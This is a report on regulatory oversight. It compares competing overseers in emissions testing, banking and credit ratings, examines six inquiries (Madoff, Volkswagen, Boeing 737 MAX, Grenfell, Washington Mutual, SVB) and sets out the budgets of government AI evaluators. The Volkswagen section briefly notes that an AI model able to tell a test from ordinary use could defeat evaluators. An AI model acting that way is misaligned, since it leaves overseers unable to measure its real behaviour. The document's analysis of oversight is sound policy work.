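The New York data show which cars passed, but not which ones should have. Garages also cluster in some neighbourhoods, where drivers may look after their cars better in ways the records don't capture. Back-checkers in Gujarat retested factories, but nobody retested the New York cars, so we can't estimate from the results how far competition lowered the detection rate.

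Still, competition would likely fail here because the driver wants a pass and the garage wants the driver's business. The people who breathe the exhaust want an accurate test, but they aren't the garage's customers.

### One bank, two supervisors

Many American banks have state charters, and each of these banks has both a state and a federal supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses a law that makes the two supervisors take turns examining the same bank at fixed intervals. The supervisors apply identical rules and score the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (close to failure). Because neither the bank nor the supervisors choose whose turn it is, a consistent difference between the scores must come from the supervisors.

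Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, according to the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Federal supervision also led banks to report more bad loans, lower profits and more capital.

Agarwal and colleagues found that where state supervisors were more lenient, banks failed more often and repaid less of their government assistance. This suggests that state supervisors were missing real problems, rather than that federal supervisors were too harsh. However, banks in a weak local economy would fail more often under any supervisor.

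The explanation for the leniency changed between drafts. In a draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) attributed some of the differences between states to capture by the industry and to the characteristics of supervisors' staff. A year later they emphasized concern for the local economy and differences in staff and money. In the published version they also put the local economy first, and wrote that resources explain the gap only "to some extent". They found no support in either later version for the idea that state officials were lenient in order to get jobs in banking. A better-funded state agency might therefore find more problems, but it would still have a reason to be lenient with a bank that lends to local businesses.

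State supervisors disputed the study, and their professional association sent the four researchers formal comments on the first draft (CSBS, 2012). The letter shows that two of the researchers then worked at regional Federal Reserve banks, and the Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but the fixed rotation leaves little opportunity for a biased choice of banks.

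### Banks that choose their supervisor

The rotation is compulsory, but a bank can still change who supervises it. A bank picks its main federal regulator by choosing between a national and a state charter and by deciding whether to join the Federal Reserve System (Rosen 2005, *Switching primary federal regulators*). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with national charters. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that join it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises those that don't.

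The OCC and the state agencies are funded largely by fees from the banks they supervise, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC generally don't charge state banks for examinations. So in the rotation, the more lenient supervisor was the one the bank paid. This is consistent with the idea that fees make supervisors more lenient, but it doesn't prove it, because state and federal supervisors differ in many other ways.

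Suppose a large bank pays its regulator $2 million a year, and a downgrade makes the bank 10 percentage points more likely to leave. The downgrade then costs the regulator an expected $200,000 a year, about enough to employ an examiner. The loss would be much larger for a regulator that depended on one big client, as Washington Mutual's did. A bank's departure would affect a tax-funded regulator less directly.

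Regulators have acted as though they wanted to keep their clients. In 1999 the head of the OCC flew to Memphis to persuade a bank not to switch to a Tennessee charter, according to American Banker's *Regulatory competition is hot again and that's worrisome*. Around the same time, Georgia's banking department used its website to show banks how examination fees compared under different charters. It is harder to establish whether this eagerness affects examinations. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) addresses the question directly, but other researchers were still citing it as an unpublished working paper in 2017.

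Banks can also have innocent reasons for switching regulators. In *Is Three a Crowd?*, Rosen (2003) studied why banks change their main federal regulator and what happens afterwards, and found some benefits from competition. Regulators seemed to specialize, so a bank that was changing its strategy could improve its performance by moving to one that understood the new business. Some banks also seemed to be escaping examiners who wanted to do as little work as possible, which Rosen calls a quiet life. Such an examiner might discourage a sound new line of business just because supervising it would take effort.

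Small banks have given similar reasons more recently. The Richmond Fed's *Shopping for Bank Regulators* reports that most of those that switched after the 2008 financial crisis moved from national to state charters. It quotes a law professor's view that a small bank is more likely to get a state regulator to answer the phone. But better service and weaker supervision can be hard for an outsider to tell apart, and a bank's performance soon after a switch doesn't show whether its new regulator would notice a serious problem.

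Defenders of competition between regulators argue that a regulator with no rivals may be too restrictive. Calomiris (2009) describes this as the traditional view among banking historians. The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* adds that the British bank Northern Rock got into trouble in the financial crisis even though it couldn't choose its regulator. The example shows that supervision can fail without competition, but not that competition is harmless.

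### A stricter newcomer

In the late 1980s, S&P began rating the financial strength of American insurers, a market that a single agency, A.M. Best, had dominated for decades. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) studied the effects of S&P's entry between 1989 and 2000 in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*. Insurers paid for these ratings, and no regulation required them to get one from S&P. S&P offered worse grades than A.M. Best, even though better grades might have won it business, as they did for New York's new garages.

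When both agencies rated an insurer, they gave it the same grade 58 percent of the time. S&P's grade was lower 38 percent of the time and higher 4 percent of the time. After adjusting for the kinds of insurers that sought a second rating, Doherty and colleagues estimate that S&P was 0.43 grades stricter on a four-grade scale.

Insurers paid for the stricter rating because A.M. Best's grades were broad. Suppose one grade covers insurers whose true quality is spread evenly from 60 to 80, so customers assume each one is a 70. An insurer with a quality of 78 would gain from a second grade that only insurers above 75 can get, because customers would then estimate its quality at 77.5. A more lenient agency couldn't distinguish it in this way. The insurers that went to S&P tended to be safer than others with the same A.M. Best grade. They also sold more insurance to businesses, which care more about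 an insurer's strength than households do because state guarantee funds protect households better.

In 1992 A.M. Best split its top grade in two, which let customers tell the safer insurers in that grade from the riskier ones for the first time. Insurers in the new upper half had an average estimated risk of failure of 0.18 percent a year, compared with 0.27 percent in the lower half. The timing suggests that A.M. Best was responding to S&P, but A.M. Best had also faced criticism over earlier insurance failures, and Doherty and colleagues don't treat the change as conclusive.

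The study's evidence is better on strictness than on accuracy. An agency could lower every insurer's rating by a grade without getting any better at predicting which ones will fail. The comparison also depends on a judgment about which of S&P's grades match which of A.M. Best's, based on the agencies' verbal descriptions. Even so, the study shows that a strict overseer can win clients who are free to go elsewhere.

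A private rater can also be stricter than the government. Basten and Kartasheva (2025) find in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* that A.M. Best now assesses insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than American regulators' capital standards do.

### A rater that investors pay

The Egan-Jones Rating Company sells its bond ratings to investors rather than to issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in the company's credit risk. The market also reacted more strongly when S&P changed a rating, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 summary of the study.

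Egan-Jones put a different kind of pressure on S&P than Fitch did. Investors could compare Egan-Jones's ratings with S&P's and notice when S&P was slow to react to bad news, but an issuer couldn't punish S&P for a low rating by paying Egan-Jones instead. Coverage by Egan-Jones may also make it harder for companies to hide problems. Li (2025) found in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies.

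Egan-Jones didn't choose companies at random, however. If it started covering companies when investors were becoming nervous about them, S&P may have looked harder at those companies for the same reason. Regulation is another possible cause. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings* attributes improvements at issuer-paid agencies to tighter rules that threatened their market power. But similar evidence comes from China, where Hu and colleagues reported in 2019 that ratings inflation at nine issuer-paid agencies fell after a rater with a different source of income entered the market.

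Charging investors doesn't guarantee better ratings. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors can also want inflated ratings. Some have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they would like a good rating on a risky bond that pays a high return. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher returns.

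### Four questions about competition

The results make more sense if we ask who chooses the overseer, who pays it, whether its errors become visible, and whether accuracy brings it more business.

| Study | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Do errors become visible? | Does accuracy win business? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Milbourn | Moody's and S&P rate nearly every bond, but the issuer can refuse to pay | Issuer | Yes, but often years later | Only through a long-term reputation | More generous and less informative ratings, though disputed |
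| Bennett and colleagues | Driver | Driver | Rarely | No, drivers leave after a fail | More passes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The law sets the rotation, but a bank can change its charter | Bank pays the state supervisor, but generally not the federal one | Mainly when a bank fails | Probably not | More lenient state supervisors |
| Rosen; Kisin and Manela | Bank, through its charter | Bank, at some agencies | Mainly when a bank fails | Expertise can, but so might leniency | Some benefits, according to Rosen |
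| Doherty and colleagues | Insurer | Insurer | Yes, when an insurer fails | Yes, because business customers value a strict grade | Stricter newcomer and finer grades |
| Xia | Investors decide whose ratings to buy | Issuers pay S&P, investors pay Egan-Jones | Yes, investors can compare the two | Yes, if investors want accuracy | More informative S&P ratings |

The table's pattern comes from a few cases whose results were already known, so it is a guide to what to check in a new market, not a tested theory. It suggests that being chosen and paid by clients doesn't always make an overseer lenient. Insurers chose and paid S&P, as drivers choose and pay garages, but insurers could earn more with a strict grade, while a driver gains nothing from a strict test.

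For frontier AI, the answer to the last question may depend on who would be hurt. A bank that buys an AI agent to handle its accounts would suffer if the agent leaked customers' data, so it might pay more for a model that had passed a demanding security test. That would give a developer with good security a reason to hire a strict overseer. But the bank gains little from knowing whether the same model could help a stranger build a biological weapon. Here the bank is in a similar position to the driver, and overseers competing for clients would probably gain by being lenient. A government that relied on private overseers for such dangers would have more reason to assign the overseers to developers itself, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors.

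An overseer paid by AI customers could put pressure on other overseers, as Egan-Jones did on other credit raters, but it would need enough information to evaluate AI systems. Public companies have to publish accounts, so a rater can judge their bonds without the companies' help. Becker and Milbourn note that issuers of more complex securities can avoid an unwanted rating by withholding information. AI developers could likewise withhold information about unreleased models.

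## Inquiry reports on six regulatory failures

An overseer can let an unsafe product through because it never finds out that the product is unsafe (a failure to detect) or because it finds out and does too little about it (a failure to act). Accident statistics usually don't show which failure occurred, but the documents and testimony in an inquiry often do.

More evaluation helps only with failures to detect risks. Suppose a regulator detects 80 percent of unsafe products but forces a fix in only a tenth of those cases, so 8 percent of all unsafe products get fixed. Perfect tests would raise that to 10 percent. Forcing a fix in half of the detected cases, with the same tests, would raise it to 40 percent.

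### The trades nobody checked

Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier clients with later clients' money instead of investing it. Between 1992 and his confession in December 2008, the SEC received six credible complaints about him and conducted three examinations and two investigations, according to Truthdig's *SEC Missed Multiple Opportunities to Bust Madoff*.

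Some of the complaints were specific. Informants pointed out that Madoff's returns hardly varied over several years and that nobody else could reproduce them with the strategy he claimed to use. According to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, one informant wrote that Madoff kept two sets of records and always carried the more interesting set with him.

The obvious way to test whether Madoff's trades had taken place was to ask an independent third party, but the SEC never did, as Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled* recounts. Madoff once gave examiners his account number at the Depository Trust Company, a clearing agency that could have confirmed whether the trades took place. Talking Points Memo reports that he later said he had expected them to call on Monday morning and expose him, but they never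 followed up.

The SEC came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud on two other occasions. Examiners drafted a letter asking a securities industry body for trading data, but didn't send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In another examination, an official asked a financial firm about trades that Madoff said the firm had cleared. The firm replied that it had no record of any activity in the period, and the official didn't follow up or tell the examiners.

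The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that financial or personal ties to Madoff had influenced the SEC's work. The law wasn't the obstacle either, because the SEC had authority to examine all of his firm's books even though he hadn't registered his hedge fund business (Hamilton, 2009).

The Inspector General put much of the blame on inexperience. Many examiners didn't understand trading and accepted Madoff's explanations. One team looked for front-running (trading ahead of clients' orders to profit from the change in price) instead of a Ponzi scheme. Its supervisor explained that front-running was "the area of expertise for my crew". At one point two teams were examining Madoff, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them.

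A shortage of money is unlikely to explain this failure. Suppose a letter and a month of reading the reply would have cost the SEC $15,000, while missing a huge fraud would cost it the equivalent of $50 million in budget and reputation. The letter would be worth sending even if the complaints had only a 1 in 3,000 chance of being right. The examiners may have put the chance lower because they couldn't judge the evidence, or each may have expected somebody else to take the blame.

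The SEC lacked skill, but it could have hired people who had it. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes how the Inspector General hired a team from FTI Consulting after the scandal to assess the examinations. An AI office could repeat the supervisor's mistake by testing mainly for cyber attacks because it employs cyber experts.

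### Cars that recognized the test

Volkswagen's regulators had plenty of skilled engineers, but they relied on a laboratory test. Software in the company's diesel cars detected when the test was under way and cut exhaust fumes until it was over, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. The scandal led to a recall of 11 million cars worldwide.

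The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested only a few dozen cars from the road each year, and neither its tests nor the manufacturers' tests revealed a problem. Testing thousands in the same way wouldn't have helped, because a test almost never detects a problem in a product that can recognize the test.

Researchers in Europe were the first to find diesel cars emitting too much nitrogen oxide on the road, according to CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University. European regulators could have followed this up. Instead, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, decided to test some diesel cars in the United States. It hoped to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, and wasn't looking for fraud.

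The council paid the university about $69,000, a little over a third of the budget the engineers had proposed (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). In the spring of 2013, the team tested three cars with portable measuring equipment (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxide, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

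The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* explains that the engineers had also arranged for the California regulator's laboratory to test two of the three cars. The Volkswagens passed there. The gap between the road and laboratory results was more suspicious than either result would have been alone.

The team found high emissions but did not find the software behind them. It submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen offered a voluntary recall that December, but the cars still polluted too much. The company's engineers admitted the cheating only in September 2015, after regulators had threatened not to approve its next diesel models. The university couldn't have made that threat, so its $69,000 study helped expose the cheating partly because an agency with legal powers took it up.

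In 2018 the EPA's inspector general reported that the agency hadn't discovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating on its own and had since improved its controls. Portable testing equipment was already available, but the agency hadn't decided to use it, which limited its capacity to detect the cheating. AI evaluators would have the same problem with a model that could distinguish a test from ordinary use, and repeating the test more often wouldn't solve it.

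### Certification by the maker's own staff

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 people at Boeing did delegated work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had only about 40 staff.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single external sensor. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed 189 people. Another sensor failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight 132 days later, killing 157, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

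In 2012, long before either crash, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure and found the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees delegated to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee's staff found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

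Delegation can improve the detection of hazards, because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than any official. But the regulator benefits only if those engineers report what they find. Suppose a Boeing engineer recognizes 80 percent of hazards but reports half of those, while an FAA engineer recognizes 50 percent and reports them all. The regulator then learns of 40 percent of hazards from the Boeing engineer and 50 percent from the FAA engineer.

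More testing might have prevented the Lion Air crash, but the second crash had more to do with the FAA's reluctance to ground the fleet. After Lion Air, the FAA knew that MCAS could bring down an aircraft, and it estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed. It issued a directive to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

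The committee's staff blamed incentives more than budgets. They called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributed it to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the pressure to produce aircraft quickly and "conflicted representation" among the committee's main findings. The staff also blamed the rules, because Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with them. If it had, a regulator could follow the law and still certify an unsafe aircraft.

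The investigation lasted 18 months and drew on two dozen official interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records, so the report's account of events is well supported. Its judgement that the FAA was captured is more debatable, partly because the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report.

### Grenfell Tower's certificates

On 14 June 2017, a fire engulfed Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London. It killed 72 people, 18 of them children, according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response*. The flames spread through cladding panels with a plastic core.

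In 2001, the government saw how dangerous such panels could be when some burned violently in a test it had commissioned. It kept the results confidential and didn't tighten the rules. By the time of the Grenfell refurbishment, it relied largely on one fairly junior official for its guidance on fire safety in buildings. The inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found that his department hadn't supervised him enough.

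Without better guidance from the government, safety depended on certifiers, who judged whether a product was suitable, and building control bodies, which checked whether a project met the regulations. Builders could hire a private inspector or use the local council's inspectors, so councils and private inspectors competed for work.

LABC, which represents councils' building control departments, issued certificates with misleading statements about products' performance in a fire, according to Beale & Co's summary of the inquiry. Manufacturers could manipulate LABC's processes, and the building control officers involved didn't know enough to assess the products. The inquiry also accused manufacturers of systematic dishonesty, so even a more competent certifier would have had to deal with companies that hid bad results.

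The inquiry found similar weaknesses in building control. The National House Building Council, which employed private inspectors, had failed to keep commercial pressure out of their work, and competition had also given councils a conflict of interest. According to CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, people saw the inspector more as a source of help than as an impartial check. The pattern resembles what economists found at New York's emissions-testing garages, though the inquiry didn't compare areas with more and less competition.

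The council's own inspector checked the Grenfell refurbishment. He told the inquiry that he sometimes had as many as 130 projects at once. Someone who always had 130 projects and worked 1,650 hours a year could spend less than 13 hours a year on each. He had little chance of discovering that a certificate was misleading, even if nobody had wanted him to be lenient.

The inquiry's recommendations covered both skill and incentives. It called for mandatory accreditation of fire risk assessors and legal recognition of fire engineers as a profession. It also asked the government to set up an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do building control. Accreditation alone might have improved inspectors' knowledge without reducing their desire to please the builder.

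### A bank its regulator didn't want to upset

Washington Mutual, with over $300 billion in assets and 43,000 employees, was the largest bank supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks. From 2004 to 2008, OTS examiners repeatedly found serious problems with the bank's lending, risk management and property appraisals, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The subcommittee counted more than 500 serious deficiencies over those five years.

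Each time, the bank promised to fix the problems and didn't. The OTS could have forced it to, but took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. The bank collapsed in September 2008. It had ignored 500 findings, and would probably have ignored any others that more thorough examiners had made.

InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* reports that Washington Mutual's fees made up 12 to 15 percent of the budget of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), more than any other bank's. The bank could have switched to another regulator and taken its fees there. The head of the OTS called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email.

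Washington Mutual's fees can't fully explain the OTS's leniency. The agency also supervised IndyMac and Countrywide, two other large mortgage lenders, and had long promoted the interests of the firms it regulated, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. It would probably have been lenient with Washington Mutual even if the bank had paid a smaller share of its costs. But the whole agency depended on fees from banks that could switch regulators, so its general leniency is also consistent with a funding problem.

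The investigators described examiners who were demoralized because their superiors wouldn't act on their findings. Such leniency may eventually also make regulators worse at detecting problems, since Gailmard and Patty's model implies that officials who expect their superiors to overrule them have less reason to become experts.

The FDIC did have a strong reason to act, because it insured the bank's $188 billion of deposits up to the legal limit on each account and would have had to cover losses on them. In *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*, Thorson (2010), the Treasury's inspector general, presented the Senate with an evaluation of the failure that his office had conducted with the FDIC's inspector general. The two offices found that the rules for sharing information were circular. The FDIC had to show that a bank was risky before it could examine the bank more closely, but it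 needed a closer examination to show this. The OTS used these rules to resist closer examination by the FDIC.

So the agency with the incentive to act lacked access and depended on an agency that had access but little incentive. The Senate subcommittee blamed weak oversight, weak standards and infighting between agencies in *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Neither the fees nor the leniency explains why Congress had left one agency dependent on the other.

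### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew quickly by taking deposits from technology companies, and many of these deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how the bank put much of the money into long-term securities while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the securities lost value. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, and the bank failed, which cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

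The Federal Reserve's San Francisco branch supervised the bank. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, which are problems that supervisors had formally told it to fix. The list suggests that supervisors were late to identify the interest rate risk, rather than that they knew of it and failed to act. At least 13 of the findings were about technology, data or information security, and six were about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money. Only one was directly about interest rates, and supervisors didn't raise it until November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

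The supervisors also gave SVB good ratings on the risks that destroyed it. They rated its liquidity "strong" until 2021 and still called its sensitivity to market risk satisfactory in August 2022. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had underestimated the bank's vulnerabilities and hadn't done enough to get the ones they did identify fixed.

The table shows how slowly the supervisors moved.

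| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | SVB passes $100 billion in assets and moves into the programme for large banks |
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on liquidity and postpone a decision on a lower governance rating |
| May 2022 | Supervisors report serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Supervisors lower the bank's ratings and plan an enforcement agreement |
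| December 2022 | A memo warns senior officials about liquidity, after clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion during the year |
| March 2023 | SVB fails while the agreement is still a draft |

Limited resources are a plausible part of the explanation. Between 2016 and 2022, American banks' assets grew by 37 percent while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent, so each supervisor had about 41 percent more assets to watch. Supervisors spent fewer hours on SVB in 2020 than in 2017, even though the bank had grown. Its examiners came mostly from a pool that dealt with smaller banks, and they may have lacked experience with larger banks' problems.

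When SVB moved into the large-bank programme, the San Francisco branch asked for 12 more people, which would have made a team of 20. The team had 15 by the end of 2022. Still, supervisors spent far more hours on the bank than before, and within months they found weaknesses in liquidity planning that the previous team had missed or thought unimportant. The extra capacity seems to have improved detection fairly quickly, but it didn't make the supervisors act quickly on what they found.

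Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticizing them. In 2021 staff dropped a planned agreement about SVB's technology because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. Later that year they considered calling the bank's governance deficient, but decided they needed more evidence, partly because colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The regulator in Boot and Thakor's model also hesitates to contradict an earlier judgement, though in SVB's case a different team had given the earlier rating.

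Critics dispute how much this pressure mattered. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, calls the review's most interesting conclusions its most nebulous. There was no formal policy that supervisors should hold back, and the evidence comes largely from interviews after the failure, when staff had a reason to blame their superiors.

The review also blames a 2018 law that loosened the rules for medium-sized banks. After Congress passed it, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer attention to SVB by at least three years. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* argues that inflation and rising interest rates better explain the failure. According to Fortune (2023), the review acknowledges that stricter requirements might not have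 prevented the failure.

Another explanation, from testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), is that examiners already had considerable tools but paid attention to the wrong risks. The long list of technology findings supports this. If so, hiring more examiners without changing what they looked for might only have produced more findings of the same kind. Both explanations could be true, since a small team from the pool for smaller banks is more likely to check what it already knows.

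Nobody above the supervisors noticed a problem either. The Federal Reserve's board in Washington grades its regional branches. Every year from 2019 to 2022 it rated San Francisco's supervision of regional and large banks "effective" or "strong", and in 2022 it praised the SVB team's ability. Washington officials also took part in supervising large banks, so they were partly grading their own work.

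### Which failures more evaluation would have fixed

The table compares the six cases. The people listed under "who could have read it" either had the signal or could have obtained it easily.

| Case | Signal | Who could have read it | What was missing | What investigators mainly blamed | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | Six credible complaints | SEC examiners | Skill and coordination | Inexperience | To detect |
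| Volkswagen | High emissions on the road | American and European regulators | A test the cars couldn't recognize | Weak controls against cheating | To detect |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A test pilot's slow response, then a crash | Boeing's delegated staff, then the FAA | Independence and information, then willingness to act | Incentives and law | To detect, then to act |
| Grenfell Tower | A fire test in 2001 | Government, then certifiers | Skill, time and independence | Incentives, incompetence and poor guidance | Both |
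| Washington Mutual | Over 500 serious deficiencies | OTS | Willingness to use its powers | Incentives | To act |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Liquidity problems and falling bond values | Federal Reserve | Experienced staff, then speed | Poor supervision, policy and law | Both |

Better evaluation would clearly have helped with Madoff and Volkswagen, and in both cases it would have cost little. But the agencies needed a different test, or someone who would think to use one, and would have gained little by spending more on the kinds of checks they already did. The SEC had already examined Madoff several times, and the EPA could have tested ten times as many cars without finding the software.

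More evaluation would have done almost nothing at Washington Mutual, where the regulator already had hundreds of findings. The Boeing case after the first crash is similar. At SVB, earlier and better examinations could have given supervisors more time, but they might have spent some of it collecting more evidence before acting.

The two kinds of failure aren't always easy to separate. The official who learned that a firm had no record of Madoff's trades didn't recognize that this fact was decisive. His failure to act can also be seen as a lack of skill, since he had to understand the reply before he had any reason to act on it. And a regulator that doesn't intend to act may avoid finding out about a hazard, because after an accident a documented hazard is more embarrassing than an unknown one. The British government's secrecy about its 2001 fire test raises this possibility.

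### What an inquiry can't establish

Governments choose these cases because something went wrong, which makes common weaknesses look like causes. Suppose 80 of 100 regulators are short of staff, and each of the 100 has a 5 percent chance of a disaster whether it is short of staff or not. On average there will be five disasters, four of them at understaffed regulators. Investigators who looked only at these five might reasonably blame understaffing, even though it made no difference.

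Determining whether staffing matters requires a comparison with agencies that didn't fail, similar to the one in the study of savings banks that lost their supervisors when an office moved to Dallas. The SVB review includes a small comparison, which shows that the bank received fewer supervisory resources than similar banks through 2021. This makes a staffing explanation more believable, but the review has much less information on whether supervisors were also slow with banks that survived.

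Hindsight is another problem, because investigators already know which signals were important. Suppose an agency receives 5,000 complaints, 50 of them true. If 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones look credible, only 45 of the 540 credible complaints, or about 8 percent, are true. An official who dismissed one of these as false would usually have been right. This defence is weak in Madoff's case, since the SEC had several complaints about the same man and an easy way to check them. It is stronger for SVB, where supervisors in 2020 would have had to anticipate the fastest rise in interest rates for decades.

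Investigators can also have interests of their own. An agency that reviews itself may prefer to blame a staff shortage, which supports a bigger budget, or a policy that previous leaders chose. After Signature Bank failed in the same week as SVB, its regulator, the FDIC, said it had too few staff to supervise the bank properly. That may well be true, but the explanation also suits the agency. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of SVB in about six weeks. Its inspector general reached broadly similar conclusions later that year, though an outsider would have been a stronger check.

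Most inquiries list several causes without estimating how much each contributed. The SEC's Inspector General concluded with unusual firmness that the agency could have exposed Madoff at any time after June 1992 by taking a few basic steps. He could be that firm because a single honest reply from a clearing house would have revealed the fraud. No one can be as confident that five more supervisors would have saved Silicon Valley Bank.

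## The record of government AI evaluators

The British and American governments opened offices to test AI models in 2023, and the EU followed in 2024. Nobody has retested a sample of their work, as engineers did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat, so their detection rates are unknown. Their budgets, staff and powers are easier to compare.

The table uses the latest figures, though some are a year old. DSIT, the British technology department that housed the AI Security Institute (AISI) until a reorganisation in July 2026, reported the numbers of technical staff and models tested. The British pay range comes from a job advert, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, gave the AI Office's staff numbers in a reply to the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s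 AI Office*. Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the figures for EU pay, EU funding and total British staff.

| | UK AISI | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Roughly $80–90 million a year, judging by press comparisons | $10 million a year from Congress, about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | €46.5 million (about $55 million) to begin with |
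| Staff | About 250 in August 2025 | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 140 |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | – | Most of the 40 or so people in the safety unit |
| Technical pay | £65,000–145,000 (about $88,000–196,000) | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale | About $55,000–120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access, order changes, restrict models and fine |
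| Access before release | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand access to models since August 2026 |
| Evaluations | More than 30 models tested, and a first trends report published | Tests models, but stopped publishing assessments in June 2026 | Still building its own test environments in September 2026 |

### The US budget

Congress gave the US centre $10 million in each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 financial years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress counts half of the loan in each year, which brings the total for 2026 to $15 million.

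This explains why reports disagree about how far the US is behind the UK. Transformer compares the British budget with $15 million and finds it almost six times as large. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) compares it with $10 million and finds it about eight times as large. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The gap is much wider as a share of total government spending. The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK on that measure, which is more than 50 times what the centre had in 2026.

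In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would be only a third more than the centre has just had, counting the loan that runs out after 2026, though it would be double the centre's funding without the loan. An authorization only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year.

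The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it on the grounds that nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Transformer's sources gave a different reason, that a House rule stops a bill from exceeding a limit set by the committee in charge of appropriations, currently $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The cap could matter as much as the money, since the centre may have little use for a larger budget if it can't hire more experts.

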